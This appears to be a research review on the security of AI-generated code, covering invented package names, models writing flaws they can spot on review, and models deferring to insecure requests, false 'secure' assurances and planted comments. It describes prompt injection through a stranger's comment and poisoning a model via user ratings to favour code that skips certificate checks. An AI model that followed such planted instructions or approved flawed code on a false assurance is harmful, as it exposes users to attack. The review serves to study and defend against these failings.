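The tests of SVEN, SafeCoder, constrained decoding and PromSec measured security and functional correctness but did not check whether package names exist, and Churilov left out fine-tuned models. Spracklen and colleagues found that CodeLlama-7B, one of the models SafeCoder was built on, invented 26.28% of its package names. Nobody seems to have run the SafeCoder version on the same prompts for comparison.

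The closest evidence to a before-and-after test comes from secure prompting. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, build 100 web applications each, with and without a fixed paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph reduced scanner findings per application by 35%, but it also raised the number of packages declared per application from about three to more than six. Some of these were unnecessary. In a group of applications with no user accounts, 95% declared a login or session package with the paragraph, compared with 45% without it.

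Andročec doesn't report whether all the packages existed, but 386 of the 400 applications built and started. An application that declares a non-existent package would normally fail to install, so few of those 386 can have contained an invented name. But the agents may have invented names and then replaced them, since coding agents can install packages and fix errors as they work, and Andročec regenerated any application whose build failed. Such errors are only corrected if the installation fails, and it won't fail if an attacker has registered the invented name.

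Doubling the number of packages in an application can increase the risk that it contains an invented name, even if the model invents names no more often. Suppose each name has an independent 4% chance of being invented. An application with three packages then has a 12% chance of containing at least one invented name, and an application with six has a 22% chance. The model would have inherited the failing unchanged, as measured by the share of names invented, but the developer would face nearly twice the risk.

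### Training a model to stop inventing names

Training can greatly reduce the invention of packages, but it has to target the problem. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the models' own earlier answers, with the invented packages removed. Both models then invented far fewer packages, but one model's score on HumanEval halved. The researchers nevertheless write in their abstract that their remedies maintain code quality. The score may have dropped because the training answers were lists of packages, which gave the models no practice in writing programs.

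Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried a more selective method called adaptive unlearning. Like SVEN, it treats tokens differently according to their role. The model recommends packages, a program checks each name against a copy of PyPI's list, and the loss has a separate term for each kind of token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + 1.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{invented}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rest}}$$

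The first term raises the probability of real package names. The last applies to all the surrounding text and keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Without it, the model's coding ability deteriorated severely. The middle term penalises an invented name $y$ according to how its probability has changed since training began:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{invented}} = -\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)$$

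Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, a name that is as likely as before adds 0.69 to the loss, and a name that has become ten times less likely adds 0.10. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and training continues on the new version.

| Model and method | Invented names, before | Invented names, after | Coding score, before | Coding score, after |
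|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, fine-tuning | 16.1% | 2.7% | 51.4% | 25.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B, fine-tuning | 26.3% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, unlearning | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, unlearning | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

The coding score is HumanEval for the two fine-tuned models and an average of four tests for the other two. Unlearning clearly did less harm, though it still lowered the larger model's score by about four points. However, the 40 prompts used to test unlearning were rewordings of the 20 training prompts, so the results show that the gain holds for reworded prompts but not whether it extends to new tasks.

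Instructions alone had a smaller effect. Li and Gao gave GPT-4o-mini about 20,000 programming questions, and 7.5% of the packages it named did not exist. Telling it not to recommend anything that couldn't be retrieved lowered this to 6.4%, and telling it to avoid packages lowered it to 5.7%. A longer procedure lowered it to 3.6% by having the model label each package as existing or not, then rewrite the program using only those it had labeled as existing. But the instruction to avoid packages produced the fewest invented names in total, 46 compared with 57 for the longer procedure, because the model named only about half as many packages.

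### Checking names against a registry

Looking up every package name before anyone installs it is easy and reliably catches names that nobody has registered. But it fails once an attacker has registered the name, which is why Spracklen and colleagues reject a simple list of existing packages as a defence. A list of well-known packages would be safer, but someone would have to keep it up to date, and it would exclude legitimate packages that few people use.

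The check can also flag correct code, because a package and the module it provides often have different names. For example, developers install `opencv-python` but import it as `cv2`. Raj and Sahu handle 24 such cases with a table, and use their classifier to look for suspicious packages that do exist. The classifier relies mostly on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to GitHub, both of which an attacker could fake.

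Adaptive unlearning has a related weakness, because it uses the registry to decide which names to reinforce. If an attacker had already registered an invented name, training would make the model recommend it more often. Churilov's results suggest this would be rare, since only about 1% of invented names were registered in six months.

Many hallucinations involve no invented name at all. *Refusing the Impossible* estimates that a registry or import check could flag 47% of the hallucinations it found. Another 43% used only real code, and to catch those a tool would have to check what the comments and explanations claim about the program. The handler that calls `shlex.quote` and discards the result would be a case of this kind if its comment said that the username was now safe. (Some authors also count working but insecure programs as hallucinations, and a registry check can't catch those either.)

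### Why hardening might change the rate

Hardening could make models invent packages and functions more often, though its actual effect is a matter of conjecture. Security advice often calls for a protective library, and a model that doesn't know a suitable one may make up a plausible name. A model that has learned the shortcut of linking security with words like `safe` and `escape` can also easily combine them into the name of a function or package that doesn't exist. SafeCoder's penalty on flawed code might contribute too, because on an unfamiliar task the penalty makes the usual answer less likely without providing a real alternative.

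There are also reasons to expect hardened models to invent less. SVEN's training pairs come from real repairs, which mostly call functions that exist, and many repairs need no new package. The list version of the username handler, for example, uses only what Python provides. A method that runs tests while it works, as SecGent does, should detect a missing function or package, but PromSec's scanner would not.

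Defenses applied at inference time can reduce or increase the rate of invented packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models invented 24.7% of their Python packages on average under ordinary sampling. Adding relevant retrieved information to the prompt lowered this to 11.5%, but DoLa, a decoding method meant to make answers more factual, raised it to 32.3%.

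SVEN probably does little to change how often a model invents packages. Its KL term keeps the model close to the base model on unchanged code, including most import lines, so it should name packages, real or invented, much as the base model does. Secure prompting is more likely to increase the number of invented names per program, because the model names more packages.

A comparison of a model before and after hardening should exclude empty programs but keep broken ones, because a program that imports a non-existent package usually fails its tests. It should report the share of named packages that are invented and the number of packages named per program.

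## Why do models write flaws they can recognise on review?

A model asked to hash passwords for a website might write this:

```python
def hash_password(pw):
    return hashlib.sha256(pw.encode()).hexdigest()
```

The site stores the hash instead of the password and compares hashes when a user logs in. The function does this correctly, so it passes its tests. But the same password always produces the same hash, so an attacker who steals the hashes can look them up in a precomputed table. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, recovered a six-letter password from its SHA-256 hash this way in a hundredth of a millisecond. A secure version would use a slow function such as bcrypt and mix a random value, called a salt, into each password. A capable model can explain all this when asked to review the function for security, even if it wrote the function itself.

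The most likely explanation is that the usual way to do a task is often insecure, and an ordinary request doesn't prompt the model to do it differently. If so, a hardening method may only need to get the model to use security knowledge it already has. The evidence supports this for some familiar flaws in capable models. But models are less reliable reviewers than the most striking figures suggest, and making them apply this knowledge often breaks the program.

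### Is an unsalted hash a hallucination?

Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, call the password function a "security hallucination", which they define as a program that passes every functional test and fails at least one security test, in other words a working but insecure program. A hallucination in the usual sense presents something false or non-existent as real. The password function doesn't do that. It leaves something out, but the `sha256` it uses exists and does what its documentation describes.

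The definition also covers programs that break a rule missing from the prompt, even though a model that fails to guess such a rule hasn't made anything up. For example, 98% of the tasks about unlimited use of resources (CWE-770) include a test for a limit that the prompt never states.

Omissions such as the missing salt are also hard for scanners to find, because scanners mostly search for dangerous code that is present. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, scanners reported a relevant problem in 15% of the working but insecure programs and in 12% of the secure ones.

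### Confident and repeated flaws

Rahman and colleagues gathered 899 tasks with executable security tests, 819 of them from SecCodePLT. Twelve models wrote up to six programs for each task, 63,684 in total. Between 24% and 60% of the working programs from each of the 11 open models were insecure, as were 21% of those from GPT-4.1-mini. On a set of 80 tasks, the figures were 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

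Two coding agents left about a third of their working programs insecure on the same 80 tasks. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3-8B, so the result may be due more to the small models than to the use of agents.

The flaws were also consistent across repeated attempts. For 86% of the insecure programs, every other program the same model wrote for the same task at the same temperature was also insecure. This is slightly weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because each program had at most two others to compare with, and half of the programs were generated at a temperature of 0.2, at which a model's answers vary little. Still, generating the program again would rarely have produced a secure one.

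The task explained 57% of the variance in whether a working program was insecure, and the model explained only 6%. Programs for the same task are therefore far from independent evidence. Some tasks may have a common insecure solution that every model has learned. Others may have a security test that almost every program fails because the prompt omits the requirement. The 57% is consistent with both explanations, but only the first involves knowledge that the model has and doesn't use.

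Many methods for detecting hallucinations look for signs that the model was unsure. Entropy measures this uncertainty. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of one bit, while a token that the model picks about 99.9% of the time has roughly 0.01 bits. Rahman and colleagues prove that a stretch of code $W$ can't carry more information about the program's security than the expected total entropy of its tokens:

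$$I(\text{security};\, W) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \in W} H_t\right]$$

If a line has ten tokens with 0.01 bits of entropy each, it reveals at most 0.1 bits about whether the program is secure. When half of the model's programs for the task are secure, determining whether a given program is secure takes one bit, so the line supplies at most a tenth of the information needed. The model writes almost the same line in secure and insecure programs, so the line barely helps distinguish them. A reviewer can still see the flaw by drawing on knowledge of hashing that the writer's probabilities don't reflect.

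The measurements agree with the theory. When one secure and one insecure program were compared, the model that wrote the code was more uncertain about the insecure one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the CWEval tasks, the figure was 47%. In one program, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B passed a user's text to Python's `eval`, which runs whatever code it receives. The model had been most uncertain about a blocklist several lines earlier and much less uncertain about the call to `eval`.

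A high token probability means only that the model nearly always writes that token. It doesn't show that the model would rate the program as secure if asked, so it isn't enough to call the model overconfident.

### Reading the program as a reviewer

Since the writer's probabilities reveal so little, SPLASH uses a reviewer's instead. Its measure, audit pressure, works as follows:

1. SPLASH removes the program's comments, so that a remark such as "prevent path traversal" can't sway the reviewer.
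2. A second model, the auditor, receives the task and the program. Its instructions are to review the code as an attacker would and to output it unchanged if nothing needs fixing.
3. The auditor doesn't write its answer. SPLASH feeds it the original program one token at a time and records the probability it gives to each token.
4. SPLASH repeats this with an instruction to review readability and style.
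5. For each token it subtracts one log-probability from the other:

$$d_t = \log P_{\text{style}}(x_t) - \log P_{\text{security}}(x_t)$$

6. It sets negative values to zero and adds up the rest within each statement. The statement with the highest total is the likeliest location of a flaw, and this total is also the program's score.

SPLASH picks the lowest-scoring of several candidate programs. In the `eval` example, the style review gave the token after `eval` a probability of 51% and the security review gave it less than 1%, so this token alone adds at least 3.9 to the statement's total. The security review gave a probability of 74% to text that would have parsed the input safely. An awkward variable name would add little, because both reviews would be likely to change it.

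The method can also detect a missing check, because the auditor gives a low probability to the line that appears where it would have inserted one. In the password function, that line would probably be the call to `hashlib`.

With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as the auditor, SPLASH chose a secure program in 74% of the cases where a choice mattered, compared with 54% for a random pick and 65% for the writer's own uncertainty. Asking the same auditor a yes-or-no question about whether each program contained a vulnerability did equally well (74.2% against 74.3%), so SPLASH's contrast between two reviews gave no benefit in choosing a program. SPLASH's advantage is that it also points to a line. It ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of insecure programs, compared with 9% for a random order. But this test covers only flaws that a scanner could also locate, so it under-represents the omissions that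 SPLASH is meant to be good at finding.

The choice among the six programs mattered for security in 1,305 cases, about 13% of all pairings of an open model with a task. In the other cases, the six did not include both a working secure program and a working insecure one. Picking the best candidate can't help when a model makes the same mistake in all of them.

### How good are models at reviewing their own code?

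Blain and Noiseux report the most striking result on self-review. They used Z3, a program that searches for inputs satisfying given logical conditions, to prove that flaws in generated code were real. A typical case is a C function that reserves memory for `n` four-byte integers. If `n` is $2^{30}+1$, the size is $2^{32}+4$ bytes, which is too large for a 32-bit number. The size wraps around to 4, so the program reserves space for one integer and then writes far beyond it.

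When asked for a security review of 89 programs they had written, all with proven flaws, the models correctly identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. Results ranged from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to all 17 for Mistral Large. Yet telling the models in advance to follow good security practice lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, or ten programs in 250, and memory flaws hardly changed.

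Both experiments used only 50 prompts and models that were already old in 2026, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company whose tool did the measuring. The biggest problem is that every program in the review had a flaw, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. Llama 3.3 70B may have benefited from this. It caught 14 of its 17 flaws in the review, but it also flagged every program, clean or not, in the manual check by Dai and colleagues.

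Models do worse at review in studies that count false alarms. On 148 of the SPLASH tasks, with false alarms held to 12%, GPT-5.6 Sol flagged only 21% of the working but insecure programs. The 32B auditor flagged 27% with its yes-or-no answer and 32% with audit pressure. Tests for unstated requirements probably lower all of these figures, since a reviewer can't know those requirements any more than the model that wrote the code could. *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (2026) also finds that single models are far better at patching a known vulnerability than at detecting or classifying one.

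How well a model recognises its own flaws also depends on its size. When open models audited their own programs with the SPLASH method, they picked a secure one in 67.5% of cases on average. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so in 76% of cases, but Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B did so in 50%, which is worse than picking at random from its programs (56%). For the smallest models, a lack of knowledge may explain insecure code as well as a failure to use knowledge does.

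### When the reasoning mentions a check that the code lacks

Having a model explain its plan before writing code is another way to see what it knows. In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) had four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters write C++ functions from public requirements documents, with three to six steps of reasoning before each function. They ran every task twice, once with a general prompt and once with a prompt that asked for secure, defensive code.

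The security prompt raised the share of reasoning steps about security from 7.1% to 18.1%, and the share of functions containing a recognisable check from 22.9% to 39.2%. But of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, 50.1% contained no recognisable check under the security prompt, and 66.5% contained none under the general prompt. When Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B had to validate a web page, its reasoning described parsing the HTML, scanning for harmful content and using two libraries, but the function it wrote contained only comments and `return true`.

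Small models given a security prompt may add cautious language regardless of the task. Their reasoning about security rose by about 10 points for requirements with security content and by 11 for those without. However, these models could barely write the programs. More than a quarter of their functions were stubs, and at most 22% of any model's files compiled, so a missing check may reflect weak programming more than a failure to use security knowledge. The measure is also crude, because Mahmud and colleagues searched for keywords and code patterns and counted any check, whether or not it was the one described in the reasoning.

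Larger models can also write a flaw they identified earlier in their reasoning. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied six open reasoning models on 173 tasks. One task was to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. Early in its reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B noted that `#` and `?` made a prefix invalid, but its draft rejected only slashes and empty prefixes. The model reviewed the draft, judged it sufficient and delivered it unchanged. With the prefix `evil.com#`, the resulting address leads to `evil.com`, because nothing after the `#` counts as part of the domain.

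Here the model clearly had knowledge that it didn't use, since the missing characters appear in its own reasoning. It is harder to tell how common such cases are. Among runs whose reasoning mentioned security, 5% to 61% still produced working but insecure code, depending on the model and benchmark. That count relies on word stems such as "secur", and a model can mention security without noticing the flaw in question.

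### Can a method simply elicit the knowledge?

Several research groups have looked for the unused knowledge inside the model. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, compare a model's internal activations on matched secure and insecure programs. The average difference is a vector $v$, and they find that this signal often registers a flaw while the model is writing it. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the vector to the activations $a$ at each step:

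$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha v$$

Sandoval (2026) reports in *The Format-Reliability Gap* that using one such vector for each type of vulnerability cut insecure output by up to 74%. In his account, the security signal is present from the early layers but is outweighed at the last, where the model favours fluent, well-formatted code. He says it is unclear whether his finding holds for other architectures and model sizes. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest in *DeepGuard* that signs of a vulnerability become harder to detect near the output.

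Steering gives the model no examples of secure code while it generates, so its success suggests that the model already distinguishes safer code from riskier code. In *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), steering each of five models with a single vector made their cryptographic code safer, even for kinds of misuse that were not used to construct the vector. But a vector could instead encode a general preference for cautious-looking code, the same shortcut that hardened models may have learned from their training pairs. An internal signal also does not guarantee that the model can use it in review. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) finds that a simple classifier reading the activations separates secure from vulnerable code more accurately than the model does when prompted.

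SVEN also seems to elicit knowledge the model already has. Its tiny prefix greatly improved security and helped somewhat with weaknesses outside its training data. That would be surprising if the model had to learn secure coding entirely from the prefix, though it could have learned the common repairs for nine CWEs that way.

A more direct test is to have a model criticise its own program and rewrite it. *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026; not the 2025 *SoK*) reports this test for Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on 119 CWEval tasks. It also covers a security reminder in the prompt, a version of Qwen hardened with SafeCoder, and a coding environment in which GPT-5.1 could use files and a command line.

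| CWEval | Qwen2.5-14B: works | Qwen2.5-14B: secure and works | GPT-5.1: works | GPT-5.1: secure and works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.9% | 41.2% | 84.9% | 60.5% |
| Security reminder | 68.1% | 42.9% | 82.4% | 72.3% |
| Self-criticism | 48.7% | 37.0% | 59.7% | 57.1% |
| SafeCoder | 65.5% | 40.3% | | |
| Coding environment | | | 96.6% | 91.6% |

The reminder helped GPT-5.1 considerably, mostly on programs that already worked, as one would expect if the model could already make the repair and only needed prompting. It did little for Qwen. After self-criticism, the programs that still worked were safer, but so many others had broken that both models' joint scores fell slightly. In one case, GPT-5.1 replaced an encryption mode with a more secure one, and the other half of the system could no longer decrypt the data. The coding environment added no security knowledge but did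 best, probably because it helped the model build programs that ran.

Warnings about specific flaws seem to work better than general criticism. SecReason scans the draft inside a model's reasoning and inserts a warning as soon as a rule matches. On tasks where two models had written flawed code unaided, this raised the share of code that was both secure and working from below 15% to between 73% and 98%. But Han and colleagues had calibrated the rules to the test corpus, and each warning names the weakness and suggests a remedy, so it gives the model knowledge as well as drawing out what it already knows.

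Models may sometimes seem not to use what they know because the request leaves out the security requirements. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gave a model the security requirements relevant to each of 59 DualGauge tasks. The share of tasks for which the code passed all the security tests rose from 44% to 78%. The share for which it was both secure and working did not improve significantly, mostly because the stricter code failed functional tests that assumed values the task had not stated. The model could evidently follow the requirements when given them, but this doesn't show whether it would have known which ones applied.

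### The gap in a hardened model

SPLASH assessed code from models that were not hardened, and Blain and Noiseux, Mahmud and colleagues, and Han and colleagues also tested unhardened models. Their results describe a failing that hardened models could inherit. Patir and colleagues come closest to testing whether they do, because they compared SafeCoder with its base model.

A test of 6,382 questions about published secure coding rules measured the models' knowledge. SafeCoder's scores stayed within one point of the base model's on each set of rules, and no model tested averaged below 86% on any set. On CWEval, the base model wrote a working but insecure program for 33 of the 119 tasks, and the SafeCoder version did so for 30. With one program per task, that difference could easily be due to chance. By this measure, SafeCoder inherited almost all of the base model's gap between knowing secure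 coding rules and writing secure code.

SafeCoder did better on BaxBench, a set of 392 web application tasks, where the number of programs that were both secure and working rose from 15 to 33. Patir and colleagues think SafeCoder mainly helped the model use web frameworks correctly. But the share of working programs that were secure also rose, from 30% to 49%, so better programming can't be the whole explanation.

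Knowing a rule is different from spotting a violation of it in code, and apparently nobody has asked a SafeCoder model to review its own flawed programs. (The original SVEN models only complete code, so they couldn't easily answer such a question.) Two of SafeCoder's failures suggest that the gap has more than one cause. In one program, it put a user's text into a web page without escaping it, although the model could explain why escaping is necessary. A reminder might have prevented that. In another, it had to put a user's value into a web response header, and it first checked that the value was valid UTF-8, a standard encoding that includes the line breaks an attacker needs to insert extra headers. A reminder to validate input would not have helped there, because the model was already validating the input, but for the wrong property.

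## Do models give way to insecure requests and false assurances?

Ordinary models often write insecure code when a prompt asks for it, and they often accept flawed code when told it is safe. Only some of this is sycophancy, because people can have good reasons to ask for insecure code, and some of the instructions a model follows don't come from its user. There is little evidence on hardened models. SVEN and SafeCoder wrote less secure code under cue inversion, but that test had no base model for comparison, and it measured obedience to advice more than deference to a person.

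### One handler, four reasons

A model can end up writing or approving the original username handler, with its shell command, for four different reasons.

| Case | Prompt | Does the user understand the flaw? | Is it sycophantic to go along? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching demo | "Write a user route with a command injection flaw for my security class." | Yes | No |
| Mistaken belief | "Write the user route with `shell=True`. Usernames are short, so it's safe." | No | Yes |
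| False assurance | "Our security team has cleared this route. Is it ready to go live?" | No | Usually |
| Planted comment | "Finish this file." A stranger's comment in the file asks for the shell command. | No | No |

When a teacher asks for a flaw by name and knows what it does, a model that writes it is being helpful, but a scanner would still count the program as vulnerable.

The user with the mistaken belief wants a safe route but is wrong about how to get one. A model that goes along with the belief follows the user's instruction but fails to give the user what they want. The test for sycophancy is again whether the model answers differently without the user's remark.

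The false assurance is harder to judge, because a model should sometimes rely on what people tell it. If the model has no access to a company's gateway, accepting a claim that the gateway rejects odd usernames may be reasonable. But the claim that this route is clean can be checked against code the model has access to. The same comparison applies here, and it also helps to test the claim in a scanner's log instead of the user's message. If the model's verdict changes just as much, it is influenced by any earlier verdict, not by the user's in particular.

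A model that follows the planted comment obeys someone the user never meant to put in charge. Security researchers call this serious failing prompt injection. It is not sycophancy, because the user has expressed no view about the shell. The same comment would be a legitimate instruction if the developer had written it, and a model often cannot tell who did.

### How training on approval can produce deference

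Many chat models go through a stage of training on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the standard version, the chance that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

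If training reaches its ideal end point, it reweights the model's earlier answers by their scores:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how firmly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. As an invented example, suppose that raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user 55% of the time. The score difference is then 0.2, and with $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4. A model that used to agree with mistaken users 20% of the time would then agree about 65% of the time. A slight preference among raters can thus become a strong tendency in the model.

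It is less clear than it once seemed whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data by Sharma and colleagues, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the question on three datasets and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence that RLHF strengthens sycophancy as mostly observational.

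Models also give way to users before any training on approval. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 30 open models at 741 saved stages of training. They gave each version a short moral question with an answer already filled in, had a user state the opposite opinion, and measured how much more often the model changed the answer than after a neutral remark. In most of the 30, this tendency was present before the final stages of training, which then raised or lowered it, typically by about 11 percentage points. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of the opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points soon after the developers added instruction-style text to the training data.

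The later stages of training mattered more for which questions a model gave way on. For one version of Tülu-3 8B, predicting those questions from the model's answers at the preceding training stage removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% when using the answers of a sibling model trained differently from the same base.

SVEN and SafeCoder do not train on human ratings, but they could leave any deference the model already had in place. If the findings on moral questions apply to code, hardening might also change which tasks a model gives way on, even if it gives way equally often overall.

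### Insecure comments and ordinary feature requests

*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) tested ten open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, none of them security-hardened. Each of 700 tasks was an unfinished web handler with an insecure request in a comment, such as to run a system command chosen by the visitor. Depending on the model, 77.4% to 92.3% of completions contained a weakness that the study's detectors rated medium or worse. On 700 ordinary Python tasks, the range was 1.7% to 5.1%.

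The comment accounts for only part of this difference, because the tasks differ too. Every handler in the insecure set passes a visitor's input to a risky operation, while most of the ordinary tasks leave little room for a vulnerability. The rates also depend on the detectors. Without the handwritten patterns, which may overlap with the flaws the comments requested, they fall to about 62% to 79% for eight models and 46% to 54% for the other two. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the comment's effect would require testing the same handler with both a secure and an insecure instruction.

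The study also doesn't test what happens when the comment conflicts with the user's own request. The prompt tells the model to complete the parts marked by the comment, and only the comment describes the task, so a model that followed the comment was doing what the prompt asked. The results are therefore good evidence that these models rarely decline or soften a plainly insecure instruction, but not that they would follow a stranger's comment over the user's wishes.

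Base models produced vulnerable code in 86.5% of cases on average, and instruction-tuned models in 84.5%. In three pairs that shared pretraining, instruction tuning lowered the rate by 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 points. Training on approval therefore can't be the main cause of this compliance. A simpler explanation is that comments in ordinary code usually come just before the code they describe, and pretraining teaches the model to continue that pattern. The pairs also show that later training can leave the behaviour almost unchanged. But instruction tuning doesn't target insecure code, so hardening might reduce the behaviour more.

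The form of an insecure request may affect whether stronger models comply. In one example from July 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request for code that would let visitors set administrator-level fields, but wrote the code when the same request appeared as a comment in an unfinished program. Munir and colleagues offer this only as an illustration.

Users can make a model's code less secure even without mentioning security. In *Usability as a Weapon*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) started with 75 scenarios and kept those for which a model's first program was both working and secure. They then added ordinary-looking requirements and checked whether the new program still worked but was no longer secure. This happened in about 82% to 86% of cases when they asked for new features, 56% to 61% when they asked for simpler or faster code, and 94% to 98% when the requirements put flexibility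 ahead of security. In one scenario, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview first wrote a safe, parameterised query to look up student records. When asked to add partial matching, simplify the code or allow arbitrary search logic, it built the query by joining strings, which let an attacker change what the query did.

Li and colleagues used another model to search for requirements likely to have this effect, so these rates don't represent everyday use. The results also mix different failings. Arbitrary search logic can't be made fully safe, so a model that complies with a request for it without a warning may be sycophantic. But partial matching can be done securely, and a user who asks for it hasn't expressed any view for the model to defer to, so a model that responds with insecure code has missed an unstated requirement. Li and colleagues call all of this reward hacking, but they tested finished models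 and did not show that a training reward caused these failings.

### False assurances in code review

Assurances that code is safe can greatly change a model's verdict on it. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six unhardened models on 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 patched files. The prompt either did not mention security or included an assurance that the file was free of the relevant type of flaw.

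| Share of files flagged | Vulnerable, neutral prompt | Vulnerable, told it is secure | Patched, neutral prompt | Patched, told it is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
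| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini let through 238 of the 247 vulnerable files after the false assurance. Claude Opus 4.5 was affected least, and the fall in its detection rate was not statistically significant.

However, GPT-4o-mini had little ability to lose, because even with the neutral prompt it flagged patched files almost as often as vulnerable ones. When Alexopoulos and colleagues read the models' explanations for the vulnerable files they had flagged, between 46% and 71% named the wrong problem. The main effect of the assurance was to make all six models flag fewer files, which is still dangerous when the files are vulnerable. It also widened the gap between how often they flagged vulnerable and patched files for every model, from about 2 points to 21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the patched files contained other real flaws, so these gaps are only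 a rough measure of accuracy.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested reassurance from a different source, an automated analysis. Eight unhardened models reviewed 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their patched counterparts. Some prompts stated that the analysis had marked the code as safe, others that it had marked the code as vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions after a "vulnerable" verdict than after a "safe" one, and Llama 3.3 caught 41 points more. GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3 instead caught about 9 points more after a "safe" verdict. False alarm rates generally changed by similar amounts.

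A careful reviewer should also take an earlier verdict into account, so a gap between opposite verdicts isn't necessarily an error. But a clean scan deserves little weight. In the sample that Dai and colleagues checked by hand, CodeQL passed 19 of 21 flawed programs and all 21 clean ones. A clean result in that sample lowers the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 47.5%. A warning would be much stronger evidence, because CodeQL raised no false alarms there.

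The author's reputation swayed some models, though it is a worse guide to whether code is secure. Mistral caught 24 points fewer flaws when the prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer than when it named a junior developer. GPT 5.2 caught 4 points more with the engineer. Claude's overall rate hardly changed because opposite shifts cancelled out. It passed 12 flawed functions only when the prompt named the engineer, and 15 others only when the prompt named the junior developer.

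Shahriar and colleagues left sycophancy out of their study because it requires a user to state a belief, but one of their tests comes close to measuring it. They told the models that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly, which hints that the user would like the code to be judged safe. This lowered detection by 25 points on average compared with a neutral prompt, while a warning about the cost of a security breach made almost no difference.

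Blunt appeals to authority may work less well on complete review products. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested Claude Code and CodeRabbit on code changes that reintroduced 33 known vulnerabilities. Claims that an expert had written the code, or that it was correct, gave no advantage that held up when they repeated the reviews. Such claims could backfire by drawing attention to the change. One Claude Code review included the remark that security engineers wouldn't need to state their credentials in code comments. Products that resist these crude claims may still give way to better arguments.

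### When user ratings favour insecure code

Human approval can also make insecure code a model's default. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that someone who can only send prompts and rate the answers can change a model's behaviour for everyone if the developer later trains on those ratings. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers. A tenth of the ratings favoured code that doesn't check a website's identity, which exposes the connection to interception. The trained model chose the insecure code in 53% of multiple-choice tasks and wrote it in 60% of open-ended ones, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

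This has a similar cause to sycophancy, since training treats a rating as a measure of quality. But it isn't sycophancy towards the people who receive the code, because they never said they wanted the check removed. Honest raters could have the same effect without meaning to. For example, a beginner might well prefer code that turns off the identity check, because that makes a common error message disappear.

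The experiment covered only one insecure pattern, and commercial developers may filter their ratings in ways that Hillel and colleagues couldn't test. A second training method was much less effective at teaching the model invented facts, and they did not try it on code. They also did not test a hardened model. If the result carries over to hardened models, a developer who trains one on user ratings could lose part of the security gain.

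### When obedience is right

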